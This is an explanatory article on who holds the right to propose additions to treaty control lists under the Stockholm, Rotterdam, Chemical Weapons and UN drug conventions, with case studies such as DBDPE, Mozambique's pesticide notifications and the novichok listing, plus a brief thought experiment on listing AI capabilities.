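# Who may propose additions to international treaty control lists

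## Control lists and the step that starts a change

A control list is an annex or schedule that names the items to which the restrictions in a treaty's articles apply. The Stockholm Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), requires each party to end its production and use of the chemicals in Annex A and restrict that of the chemicals in Annex B, apart from any exemptions. A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has consented to the treaty. Listing a chemical in Annex III of the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1998) has a milder consequence, which is that each country states in advance whether it will accept imports of the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of toxic chemicals and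 their precursors. Three United Nations conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, list narcotic drugs, psychotropic substances and the chemicals that traffickers use to make both.

### Why the list sits in an annex

Lists go out of date. Chemists make new compounds and evidence about old ones accumulates, while the articles of a treaty are hard to change by design. An amendment to the articles of the Stockholm Convention needs consensus or, as a last resort, a three-quarters majority at a conference of the parties. Three quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and even then it binds only those that have done so. A change to the lists in Annexes A, B and C needs the same vote but, for most parties, no ratification. It takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, announces it, for every party that has not refused it in writing. Silence keeps a party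 out of a treaty amendment and brings it into an annex change. (A party can reverse this default for itself by declaring, when it joins, that list changes will bind it only if it ratifies them.)

The gap is wider in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under *Article XV Amendments*, an amendment fails if any state votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted in favour ratifies it. A change to the Annex on Chemicals can pass without a vote of the full membership. It is approved if the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. The change normally binds all member states 180 days after its approval is announced.

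The Stockholm parties adopted 17 decisions amending Annex A at five meetings between May 2009 and May 2017. The secretariat's *Proposed amendments* page lists one past proposal to amend the articles in the convention's whole history, which Russia submitted in July 2018, and none now under consideration.

Governments that agree to this give up some control, since a list can grow without their signing again. One reassurance is that the articles and technical annexes limit what can be added. A chemical must meet written criteria and go through a fixed procedure before the vote. The rule on who may propose an addition is part of this fixed framework. Russia's proposal concerned the same framework, specifically Article 8, which governs listing, and Annex D, which contains the screening criteria. A treaty's drafters can therefore leave the contents of the list open, but their choice of who may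 propose additions will probably last.

### From proposal to entry into force

An addition begins when someone with the right of initiative submits a document to the secretariat, the permanent staff that administers the treaty, or to the official who fills that role. The right of initiative is the legal power to make a proposal that the treaty's bodies must process. In the drug conventions and part of the Rotterdam system, the document is a formal notification, which counts as a proposal or as part of what triggers a review.

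The secretariat then checks whether the file contains the required information, but doesn't assess the merits. Stockholm's secretariat compares a proposal with Annex D and forwards it if nothing is missing. Rotterdam's has at most six months to complete its check. Under the drug conventions, which have no such check, the UN Secretary-General must pass on every notification, together with any other information he considers relevant.

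Under the Stockholm Convention, a committee of government-designated experts reviews the proposal. It first screens the chemical against the criteria, then writes a risk profile to assess whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. Finally, it evaluates possible control measures. The committee can set the proposal aside after the screening or the risk profile, but it cannot do so after the risk profile just because full scientific certainty is lacking.

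The deciding body, usually a conference of the parties, then adopts or rejects the listing. It must consider the experts' recommendation but may depart from it. If it adopts the listing, the duties apply from the date of entry into force, which the treaties set in different ways. Under the 1961 drug convention, a decision takes effect for each party on the day that party receives notice of it. The Rotterdam conference sets the date in the decision itself. Its decision to list the pesticide terbufos, reprinted in the UK Government's *Rotterdam Convention Prior Informed Consent Amendments Annex III* (2024), set 22 October 2023 as the date for all parties.

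Parties can contest decisions at several of these stages. If the Stockholm Convention's committee sets a proposal aside at the screening, any party may resubmit it and, after a second refusal, take the matter to the conference, which can order the review to continue. Any party to a drug convention may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a scheduling decision. But these procedures offer no remedy when nobody with standing proposes a substance, because there is no decision to contest.

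### Proposing, informing, evaluating and deciding

It is easy to speak of a body's "role" in listing and so to run together four different powers.

Whoever can propose an addition can oblige others to act. Under Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), the Secretary-General must circulate a notification proposing an addition. If the accompanying information points to one of the two strictest schedules, all parties must also examine whether to apply the controls provisionally, before the World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed the substance.

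The power to supply information has no such effect. Stockholm's committee invites data from parties and observers, who may include non-governmental bodies, but only after a party's proposal has passed the screening. Supplying information can also be compulsory. Under Article 12 of the 1988 convention (UN Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 1988), each party must report every year any unlisted substance that it has identified in illicit drug manufacture and considers significant. This duty to notify does not include the power to propose a listing, which the party holds under a different paragraph and exercises by a separate act. An alert lies somewhere between a report and a proposal. A body without a full right of initiative issues a formal warning, and another body must or may respond.

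Evaluators have more power under some treaties than others. Under the 1971 convention, the WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", which leaves the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, to weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The Stockholm committee can only make recommendations. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide for a separate expert committee and leaves evaluation to the executive head and the Executive Council.

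Under the 1988 convention, the Commission decides whether to change the two tables of chemicals but cannot start a change itself. It must periodically review whether the tables are adequate, but if it finds a gap, Article 12 requires a notification from a party or the International Narcotics Control Board, the treaty's expert body, before the Commission can fill it.

One institution can hold several of these powers. The WHO may propose a substance and then assess its own proposal. The Stockholm Convention's secretariat may help a party draft a proposal and then checks whether it is complete. Partly for this reason, outsiders tend to think prominent officials have more powers than they do. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, receives proposals, may add information and evaluates the proposals'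 consequences, but cannot propose a listing.

### What has to be true before a review can start

A review starts only if someone entitled to propose knows of the danger, is willing to act and can prepare the proposal. A laboratory that understands the danger but has no right to propose cannot start a review itself. It has to persuade a government or another body that has the right.

Knowledge is the easiest of the three to pass on. Parties' annual reports under the 1988 convention give it to the Board, which can itself start a change. A party that doesn't raise a concern in a given year may still have given the Board the facts it needs to act.

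Willingness is harder to create by law, and treaty drafters have tried different wordings. Under the Stockholm and Chemical Weapons Conventions a party "may" propose, so it can lawfully do nothing even if it has all the relevant information. Under the drug conventions a party "shall" notify if it has information which "in its opinion" may require a listing. The same duty falls on the WHO under the 1961 and 1971 conventions and on the International Narcotics Control Board under the 1988 convention. Because the duty depends on the proposer's own judgement, a reluctant government can avoid it by forming no opinion. The Rotterdam Convention instead requires a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home to notify the secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. Compliance is much easier to verify because the duty depends on an action rather than an opinion, but a government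 that was unwilling to regulate in the first place has no duty to notify.

A country's ability to propose a listing depends largely on staff, data and money, and several treaties offer some help. Under the Stockholm Convention, other parties and the secretariat may assist the proposing party. On its page *Chemicals awaiting a matching notification of final regulatory action*, the Rotterdam Convention secretariat offers national authorities a guide to the notification form, a database of earlier notifications and direct assistance. For hazardous pesticide formulations, the Rotterdam Convention goes further and has the secretariat share the work of compiling the file. The proposing country describes the product, the incidents and its own response, and the secretariat collects information on toxicology, other states' experience and alternatives.

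The Rotterdam secretariat needs at least one notification from each of two regions before it can send a banned chemical's file to the committee, so one party cannot start a review alone. The three conditions must therefore be met twice, in different parts of the world. If only one of the two notifications meets the treaty's criteria, the committee cannot recommend listing, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chemicals not yet recommended for listing*.

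### The six conventions compared

Rotterdam takes up two rows in the table because it has one route for chemicals that governments have banned or severely restricted and another for pesticide formulations that cause harm under local conditions of use.

| Treaty | Who may propose | Proposers needed | Who evaluates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | One | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | Conference of the Parties |
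| Rotterdam Convention, banned or severely restricted chemicals | Any party that has taken such a measure, by notification | Two, from different regions | Chemical Review Committee | Conference of the Parties, by consensus |
| Rotterdam Convention, severely hazardous pesticide formulations | A developing country or a country with an economy in transition that has problems with the product | One | Chemical Review Committee | Conference of the Parties, by consensus |
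| Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article XV Amendments* | Any state party | One | Director-General (consequences) and Executive Council (recommendation) | States parties by not objecting; otherwise the Conference |
| 1961 drug convention | Any party or the WHO | One | WHO | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 1971 drug convention | Any party or the WHO | One | WHO | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 1988 drug convention, UNODC | Any party or the International Narcotics Control Board | One | International Narcotics Control Board | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, by two thirds of its members |

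Except on the Rotterdam Convention's main route, one proposer is enough, so a small state with the right to propose can open a review without finding an ally, whatever happens to the proposal later. The treaties differ more in who may propose. The Stockholm, Rotterdam and Chemical Weapons Conventions limit the right to parties. Each drug convention gives it to parties and to one international body, which also evaluates proposals. This suggests that the drafters saw scientific competence as a reason to let that body begin a review as well as judge one. No treaty in the table gives the right to companies, universities or campaigning organisations.

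The columns on evaluation and decision also show why a treaty can make it easy to propose additions without necessarily ending up with a long list. The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus for a listing, according to its secretariat's summary of the amendment procedure, so one party's objection at the conference can hold up a listing that two regions and the committee support.

### AI capability listings

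An AI capability listing would be an entry in a treaty annex that attaches obligations to AI systems able to do a specified thing. No treaty in force is known to contain such a list. Suppose an annex contained this entry: "AI systems able, without human help, to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in the software that runs electricity grids." The treaty's articles might then oblige each party to license the developers of any such system, require safeguards against its theft and tell the other parties that it exists.

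The entry would differ from a chemical one in at least one practical way. Terbufos has a registry number, 13071-79-9, and a competent laboratory can determine whether a drum contains it. An AI capability has no equivalent of a molecular structure, so the annex would have to specify a test: which software, how many attempts, what success rate and how much outside help. Two systems with quite different designs would both be covered if they passed, and a system that failed in March could be covered in June after an update. A proposer would need evidence from such tests, and to get it would need access to the system or to someone with access.

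## One party or two: the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions

The Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions cover many of the same chemicals but differ in how a review starts. A single government can propose a chemical to the Stockholm committee whether or not it has restricted the chemical at home. Under Rotterdam's main route, a government must first ban or severely restrict the chemical at home, and the committee will not review it until a government in another region has done the same.

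### What a Stockholm proposer has to show

Any party to the Stockholm Convention may propose a chemical for listing, according to the convention's *Overview and Mandate* page. The party need not make, use or regulate the chemical itself.

The proposal must contain the information listed in Annex D, which covers the chemical's identity and four properties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, lists these properties in *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026) as persistence in the environment, long-distance travel, build-up in living tissue and harm. Annex D sets numerical thresholds for the first three. A chemical is persistent if half of it remains after two months in water, or after six months in soil or sediment. It builds up if its concentration in aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.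 If it travels mainly by air, its half-life there should exceed two days. A party can offer other evidence if a chemical misses one of these thresholds. Annex D sets no threshold for harm, and toxicity data that indicate possible damage are enough. The party must also explain its concern and say why the chemical needs global control.

A proposer can take much of this from published studies, so it doesn't strictly need its own laboratories, but it does need people who can find the studies, judge them and defend them before a committee of experts.

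Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention sets no deadline for the completeness check and doesn't specify what happens to an incomplete proposal. The Rotterdam Convention sets a deadline and requires its secretariat to tell the party if something is missing.

A proposal that passes the screening can still wait a long time. Switzerland proposed listing a family of brominated dioxins, which are unintended by-products of waste incineration and metal processing. The committee found that they met the Annex D criteria. At its 2025 meeting, however, members wanted more evidence that the dioxins' long-range travel leads to effects on human health, and put off the decision on the risk profile until September 2026.

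Even without such a delay, listing takes years, because the committee meets once a year and the conference every two years. If the committee completes one stage a year, a chemical it first screens in September 2026 would finish its review in September 2028, and the conference could list it in 2029 at the earliest.

### Contesting a refusal

Any party may resubmit a rejected proposal, so it can go forward even if the party that first made it loses interest. The resubmitting party may add its own concerns and argue for a second look. If the committee refuses the proposal again and the dispute reaches the conference, Article 8 requires the conference to apply the same Annex D criteria and to take into account the committee's evaluation and any new information from parties or observers.

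A refusal after the risk profile takes longer to overturn. A party must first ask the conference to have the committee collect more information, for up to a year. The committee then reconsiders the proposal, with a priority set by the conference, and the party can challenge the decision only if the committee refuses again. Had the committee rejected the dioxins in 2025, Switzerland might have made its request to the conference in 2027, received a new decision in 2028 and brought its challenge in 2029.

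Under these provisions, government-appointed experts can delay a proposal for years, but they can't end it if the conference decides that the evidence meets the treaty's tests.

### Who uses the right

European governments had made all three of the proposals before the committee in September 2026. Besides the Swiss file on dioxins, the agenda on the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* page lists two flame retardants, one proposed by Norway and the other by the European Union. Three proposals are a small sample of the committee's two decades of work. Still, Norway's file suggests why a right that every party holds can end up being used by only a few.

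Norway proposed decabromodiphenyl ethane (DBDPE), which manufacturers add to electronics, car parts, building materials and textiles. According to the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*, the nomination drew on EU work. In 2025 the EU had identified DBDPE as a substance of very high concern because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, two of the four properties in Annex D. The EU's chemicals register also supplied an annual import figure of 10,000 to 100,000 tons. A government with ready access to that work has a good part of its file already written, while one without a large chemicals agency has to start from much less.

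Norway made the proposal to list DBDPE, although Canada and Australia had also adopted or announced prohibitions on it, with exemptions. Neither needed to make its own proposal, because a second one adds nothing under Article 8. Some governments make no proposal because they lack the means, and others because another government has already made one, so a short list of proposers is weaker evidence of exclusion than it first appears.

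The more serious worry is that no one will propose chemicals that do most of their damage in countries with small regulators. Those countries may lack the evidence to make a proposal, and the governments that have the evidence may have little reason to make one. Under Article 8, other parties and the secretariat can help a government prepare a proposal, but only if it already wants to make one.

DBDPE also shows that a proposal can be slow to come even when only one party is needed to make it. Its use grew over the past decade largely because companies needed a replacement for decaBDE, a flame retardant that the Stockholm conference listed in 2017. Any party could have proposed DBDPE at any time, but it didn't reach the committee's agenda until nine years after that listing.

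### Ethiopia, Russia and changes outside Article 8

One party can put a change to Annex A before the conference under Article 22, which governs the adoption and amendment of annexes, as well as under Article 8. On 21 October 2024 Ethiopia sent the secretariat a proposal to amend the annex directly under Article 22. According to the Stockholm Convention secretariat's record, it circulated the proposal four days later and invited comments, passed on further information from Ethiopia in January 2025, and put the matter on the agenda of the conference that opened on 28 April. The record includes no review by the expert committee.

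At that conference the parties reopened the listing of UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight and was already on the elimination list. They allowed its continued use in certain aircraft applications until the end of 2030, according to *From Raincoats To Conveyor Belts* (Frittelli Davies, 2026), a commentary from the African law firm ENS. This change very probably came from Ethiopia's proposal, since the secretariat records no other direct proposal to amend Annex A for that meeting.

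If so, a single developing country got its change to the conference in just over six months, while a new chemical takes two and a half years or more. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Article 22, because an exemption for an existing entry raises a narrower question than a new listing. Article 8 sets a separate procedure for new chemicals, so the short route is probably open only for entries that the conference has already adopted. The exemption also loosened a control, whereas a new listing adds one. One party's power to start a change is as useful for protecting an industry as for reporting a pollutant.

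In 2018 Russia proposed changes to the listing procedure, which the conference considered in the spring of 2019. The parties could not reach consensus, and Russia's representative withdrew the proposals at the meeting. The rule that a single party may propose an addition has therefore not changed since the convention began.

### Rotterdam's two regions

Article 5 of the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* begins with a "final regulatory action", a measure that bans or severely restricts a chemical and needs no further regulatory step by the same country. A ban covers every use within a category, either pesticides or industrial chemicals, while a severe restriction covers virtually every use. A chemical also counts as banned if its maker withdrew it from the market and there is clear evidence that it did so to protect health or the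 environment. A country that joins the treaty must report the bans it already has in force.

The rule divides the world into seven regions: Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Near East, North America and the Southwest Pacific. The EU notifies as one party and represents one region, so a ban across all its member states counts no more than a ban in Norway. Those two bans together can't satisfy the rule because both come from Europe, but bans in two small countries in different regions can.

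Once parties from two regions have submitted notifications, the Chemical Review Committee tests each one against Annex II, and at least one from each region must pass. The notifying government must have acted to protect health or the environment, and must have based its action on a risk evaluation that used sound data and reflected how people use the chemical in that country. The committee also considers whether the action will reduce use or risk, whether the reasons for it apply beyond a limited area and whether the chemical is still traded internationally. Deliberate misuse of a chemical is not sufficient grounds for listing it.

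The Rotterdam Convention secretariat counts over 200 complete notifications for chemicals that are not yet listed and still need a notification from a second region. The number of chemicals is probably lower, since several countries in one region may have notified the same one. The secretariat's count also covers only completeness, and some of these notifications would fail the Annex II criteria even if a second region notified the same chemical.

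The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025) says the committee had 35 notifications on 18 pesticides before it. There were also 35 notifications in 2024, a number that IISD's *CRC-20 Conducts Reviews Amid Questions About Convention's Effectiveness* called a record. In 2025 the committee accepted seven of the notifications and recommended one pesticide for listing. The table covers the nine pesticides on the 2025 agenda for which the Bulletin has reported an accepted notification, in 2025 or earlier.

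| Pesticide | Accepted notification | Notification from another region | Position after the 2025 meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorfenvinphos | Norway | Mozambique, refused | One region short |
| Chlorothalonil | EU | Costa Rica, refused | One region short |
| Diazinon | EU | Mozambique, refused | One region short |
| Dichlorvos | EU | None on the agenda | One region short |
| Fenamiphos | EU | Mozambique, deferred | One region short |
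| Methiocarb | EU | Mozambique, refused | One region short |
| Methomyl | Chile | Mozambique, refused | One region short |
| Thiodicarb | EU | Mozambique, refused | One region short |
| Methyl-parathion | EU | Brazil, accepted | Recommended for listing |

### Chlorfenvinphos and methyl-parathion

Chlorfenvinphos has come close to a recommendation but has not received one. The committee accepted Norway's notification in September 2022. Mozambique had also banned the pesticide and submitted a notification, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022) noted at the time that accepting it would lead to a recommendation. When the committee reviewed Mozambique's file in 2025, several members objected that the country had registered chlorfenvinphos only for treating animals, and that the survey behind the ban did not cover farmers' exposure from that use. Others replied that subsistence farmers often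 keep livestock and use whatever products they have, and that Mozambique had since stated that it did assess veterinary use. The committee decided that the file was inadequate, so chlorfenvinphos still needed an acceptable notification from outside Europe.

Methyl-parathion, an insecticide that attacks the nervous system, did get the second notification it needed. Brazil's ban took effect on 14 December 2015. The committee had already accepted an EU notification when it considered Brazil's in September 2025, but seven members doubted that Brazil had provided enough evidence of people's exposure. A smaller group worked through the question, and by the end of the week the committee had accepted Brazil's notification and recommended listing the insecticide.

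At its next meeting, on 16 September 2026, the committee adopted the guidance document that must accompany a listing. The document now goes to the conference in Panama City in April 2027, as Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026) reported. By then, more than 11 years will have passed since Brazil's ban. The conference could not have acted on the EU's ban alone, but how much of the delay the two-region rule caused depends on when Brazil sent its notification.

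### Why so many notifications fail

The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Guidance to complete the form for notification of final regulatory action* explains that governments may ban a chemical on any basis they choose. If a government did no risk evaluation, it need only say so, and its notification is still complete. But the committee can't use such a notification to support a listing, because it needs an evaluation that considered both the chemical's hazards and the exposure of people or the environment to it.

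Information about hazards can come from anywhere, but information about exposure has to reflect conditions in the notifying country. A government may still use another country's evaluation if it explains how its own conditions compare. The committee won't accept an international evaluation completed after the ban, so a government that acted quickly on limited evidence can't strengthen its case later with someone else's study.

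The main obstacle in 2025 was the requirement for a risk evaluation. Bosnia and Herzegovina had banned diazinon to bring its law into line with the EU's. Its notification failed because it had done no evaluation of its own, while the EU's notification on diazinon passed. The EU's notification on fipronil failed. Its approval of that pesticide had lapsed after the applicant did not supply the assessment of risks to bees that the EU's food safety agency had requested. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network UK (PAN UK) argued that failure to supply such an assessment was a form of risk evaluation, but committee members did not accept this.

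Mozambique had the most trouble getting its notifications accepted. Working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it had surveyed farmers and found that they were handling dangerous pesticides without protective equipment, then drawn up a shortlist for closer study and consulted the people affected. It then banned a number of products, including some not on the shortlist. Of its nine notifications before the committee in 2025, seven failed and the committee deferred the other two. In five of the seven failures, the committee had accepted a notification on the same pesticide from another region, so only an acceptable one from Mozambique was missing.

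The committee's doubts were about the evidence for each product. Thiodicarb, for instance, was not on the shortlist, and its notification failed. One member pointed out that thiodicarb quickly breaks down into methomyl, which was on the shortlist, and another asked whether Mozambique had left thiodicarb out for that reason. The chair answered that the committee can ask for omitted data but cannot ask a country to justify its decisions.

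Many members accepted that Mozambique had followed proper procedures and had good information for its bans, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, but those procedures did not meet the treaty's requirements. An observer from the United States said similarly of carbaryl that the process suited Mozambique's domestic purposes but fell short of the rigour expected under the convention. There is a reasonable case for that strictness, because other countries will rely on the file when they decide about imports. CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, also warned that repeated debate over weak files could damage the committee's credibility. PAN UK and some members argued, however, that the committee was asking for data that countries with few resources can't easily produce. The chair reminded members more than once that the treaty requires a risk evaluation, which takes less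 data than a full risk assessment.

A similar dispute held up Malaysia's notifications, which relied on food samples with more pesticide residue than the law allows. Most members thought such findings were evidence of poor farming practice and could not establish a risk on their own. A few wanted to judge case by case. The committee deferred four Malaysian files to 2026, when it also had to consider up to 22 new notifications on eight chemicals.

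The preview in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026) reports that six pesticides were carried over from 2025, including Mozambique's remaining two, carbaryl and fenamiphos.

### Pesticide formulations: one country is enough

Under Article 6 of the Rotterdam Convention, a developing country or one with an economy in transition can propose a pesticide formulation without the involvement of a second region, even if it has never banned or otherwise regulated that formulation. A formulation is the product as farmers use it, with a given strength and form, such as a 10% liquid concentrate. The country may draw on technical expertise from any relevant source.

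The route is also narrow because the treaty defines a severely hazardous formulation as one that produces severe effects observable within a short time of exposure, under its conditions of use. Poisoning among farm workers fits this definition, but a cancer that appears 20 years later does not, however strong the evidence.

Laos used the route for a 10% concentrate of the insecticide cypermethrin after reports of skin irritation and other effects among users. The government submitted these reports with its proposal, the secretariat gathered additional information, and the committee considered the file in September 2025. The committee had to apply four criteria. There must be reliable evidence that ordinary use of the product caused the incidents, and the incidents must be relevant to other countries with a similar climate and similar patterns of use. The committee also considers whether safe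 handling depends on equipment or techniques that poorer countries may lack, and how significant the effects are in relation to the quantity used.

Two members doubted the causal link because it was unclear which formulation the people affected had used. Several thought the effects were milder than those in earlier successful cases. Industry representatives said the product had entered Laos illegally and nobody could be sure of its strength. PAN UK objected that neither severity nor illegal trade is among the four criteria. PAN UK was right about the wording of the criteria, but the treaty's definition of these products does include severe effects. The committee rejected the Lao proposal and the other two formulation proposals on its agenda.

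Fenthion got further. The committee had already considered its ultra-low-volume formulations, which are concentrated liquids for spraying in very small amounts, when the 2019 conference failed to agree on them. The 2022 conference also failed to agree, the 2023 conference postponed the question, and the parties listed the formulations in 2025. Together, the Lao and fenthion cases show the whole process. The proposing country has to prove a cause from field reports and then wait until no other party objects.

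To make the first of those tasks easier, the committee spent the year to September 2026 revising the forms on which countries report incidents. It did so partly because members disagree over whether effects such as headaches can justify a listing. Better forms will help a health worker record which product a patient used, but they won't help much if the label was missing or in a language the farmer couldn't read.

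### Weighing the two-region rule

The best argument for requiring two regions is that the Rotterdam committee relies on evaluations that governments have already done. Stockholm's committee writes its own risk profile, so it can establish for itself whether one country's worry is a global problem. Under Rotterdam, a second evaluation from another region offers some protection against a mistake, a purely local problem or a ban that a government imposed to shield its own producers. Both governments have also given up the chemical themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss their concern as insincere.

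But the 2025 results suggest that meeting the rule depends less on shared concern than on whether governments in two regions can produce adequate risk evaluations. Eight pesticides ended the meeting one region short. For all of them except dichlorvos, a government in another region had also taken action and notified it, so the concern had already crossed regions, but the committee lacked a second risk evaluation that met its standard. The rule therefore favours chemicals of concern to two governments with capable regulators over chemicals of concern to one such government and several poorer ones.

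Under a milder version, the committee could require one notification that meets every criterion, plus evidence that a country in another region has banned the chemical for any protective reason. This would keep the check on one country's private motives but lose the independent second evaluation, which matters more for some chemicals than others.

The dependence on earlier bans is harder to fix. Nothing reaches the committee by this route until two regulators have noticed a danger, studied it and finished legislating. That is a serious drawback for any hazard, including an AI capability, that might spread faster than governments regulate. An unmatched notification still has some use in the meantime, because the secretariat sends a summary to all parties, and any of them can restrict the chemical without waiting for a listing.

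The trigger isn't the only reason for gaps in the Rotterdam list. If one accepted notification had been enough, the committee could have recommended eight more pesticides in 2025, but the conference decides by consensus and might well have listed few of them. Pesticides make up roughly two thirds of the chemicals on the list and almost all of those the parties can't agree on. In 2023 some parties tried to create a separate annex for the blocked chemicals and narrowly lost the vote.

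The insecticide chlorpyrifos went through the listing process of both conventions. The Rotterdam committee had accepted notifications from more than one region by October 2023 and finished its guidance document a year later. The 2025 Rotterdam conference could not agree to list chlorpyrifos, although a listing would only have required countries to say whether they would accept imports. In the same year, the Stockholm conference added it to its elimination list, with exemptions. The Stockholm procedure needs one proposer and allows a three-quarters vote when consensus fails.

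## States alone: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Only a party can propose an addition to the Chemical Weapons Convention's control list, whereas each UN drug convention also gives that right to an international body. The list stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty entered into force, until 2020, when it grew to include novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed during the Cold War. The listing took effect more than two years after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury. The dates suggest that the rule allowing only states to propose additions caused little delay after the attack, but it is harder to judge how much the rule contributed to novichoks remaining unlisted before then.

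### The timetable

Paragraph 1 of Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any state party to propose changes to the annexes. Paragraph 4 provides a quick procedure for administrative or technical changes and requires it for every change to the Annex on Chemicals. Adding a nerve agent is therefore legally a technical matter, even when relations between the states concerned are bad.

Under paragraph 5, the proposing state sends its text and the necessary information to the Director-General, who must promptly pass them on to all parties and the Executive Council. The Director-General and any party, including an opponent of the proposal, may add information. The Director-General has 60 days from receipt to evaluate how the change would affect the treaty and its implementation. The Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend adoption or rejection, which leaves it about a month if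 the evaluation takes the full 60 days.

The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or reject the proposal. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which decides it as a matter of substance. The Conference tries for consensus on such matters but can decide by a two-thirds vote. A single state can therefore delay a listing but can't veto it, whereas a single Rotterdam party can. A single state can also send the Conference a proposal that the Council recommended rejecting.

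These deadlines start only when a state makes a proposal, and Article XV sets no deadline for making one, even if the list is plainly out of date.

### What a listing adds

The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in the schedules. The Salisbury attack broke that ban even though the agent was not on any schedule. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats above the list that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

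Listing a chemical on Schedule 1, the strictest of the three, makes it subject to declarations and inspections. Alexander Kelle, a policy officer at the OPCW until 2019, describes the practical effect in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute. He explains that the secretariat wrote guidance for four situations, which differed in whether a state had declared a Schedule 1 facility and whether work on the new chemicals took place there. The delay postponed this oversight but did not make the weapon lawful. A delay of the same length would weaken a treaty more if its duties applied only to listed items.

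### Two decades without a proposal

Some information about Novichoks was public before 2018. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, described them in a 2008 book. Any party could have based a proposal on his account, but none did.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked at the agents in 2011 but had no data it could verify. The Board helps the Director-General do his job and gives specialist advice to the Conference, the Council and individual parties, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). Its position is unusually secure for an advisory body. The OPCW (2021) notes that no other disarmament convention contains a provision for such a board, and that governments stay out of the Board's dialogue with the Director-General to protect its independence. They only note the Director-General's responses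 to the Board's reports.

The Board is independent, but it cannot propose additions to the schedules. Neither can the Director-General, its main reader, so the Board's advice can lead to a listing only if a government takes it up. Kelle mentions in a footnote that in April 2018 the Board also raised the possibility of reviewing the schedules for reasons unrelated to Salisbury. No government is known to have turned that suggestion into a proposal.

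### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. The UK told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated, and that Russia had failed for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected both accusations. An OPCW team took its own samples, and on 12 April the organisation reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed the UK's identification of the chemical. The report described it only as a toxic chemical. The Annex on Chemicals still does not contain the word "novichok".

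On 4 April Guatemala asked the secretariat to tell the parties whether the attack might lead them to use Article XV. On 18 April Italy called on it to work with industry and the Board, reach scientific conclusions and propose measures. At the same meeting Russia went furthest and recommended that the Director-General draft a decision on changing the schedules. The Director-General had no power to start that procedure, but any of the three governments could have done so with a formal request. According to Kelle, they made these calls because they did not fully appreciate that the request had to come from a state.

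The Director-General could still gather evidence. On 2 May he asked the parties for information on new types of nerve agent and the Board for a detailed review. On 30 June a second exposure to the Salisbury chemical, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The Board issued its advice on 3 July. It recommended, among other things, considering whether to change the schedules to cover the new agents and their precursors, and noted how little information was available. The advice was in effect an alert, but nobody had a duty to respond to it.

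Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the Salisbury attack, to add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. One family included the agent used in the attack. The UK was not a proposer, but it told the Council in its statement, *90th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, that it fully supported the text. Because every party has the right to propose changes, the UK could leave the proposal to its allies.

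### Two proposals and two objections

The Director-General sent out his evaluation on 14 December 2018, one day before his 60-day deadline. The Council acted on the last permitted day, 14 January 2019, and recommended the proposal by consensus. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), Russia disassociated itself from that consensus but did not break it.

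By then Russia had submitted its own package of five proposals, which the secretariat received on 30 November. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel* (2019), the Dutch ambassador told the Council that the Russian text contained the same two families with a slightly narrower scope. He took this as a sign that governments broadly agreed on the need to act. The difference in scope was larger than he suggested, at least in the version that the Conference later adopted. Russia's entry for one of the families covers six compounds, while the joint entry for that family covers several thousand, even counting only those with unbranched carbon chains.

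On 25 February the Council voted to recommend rejecting the Russian package. On 9 April, five days before the 90-day period following the January recommendation ended, Russia objected to the recommendation to adopt the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the recommendation to reject Russia's.

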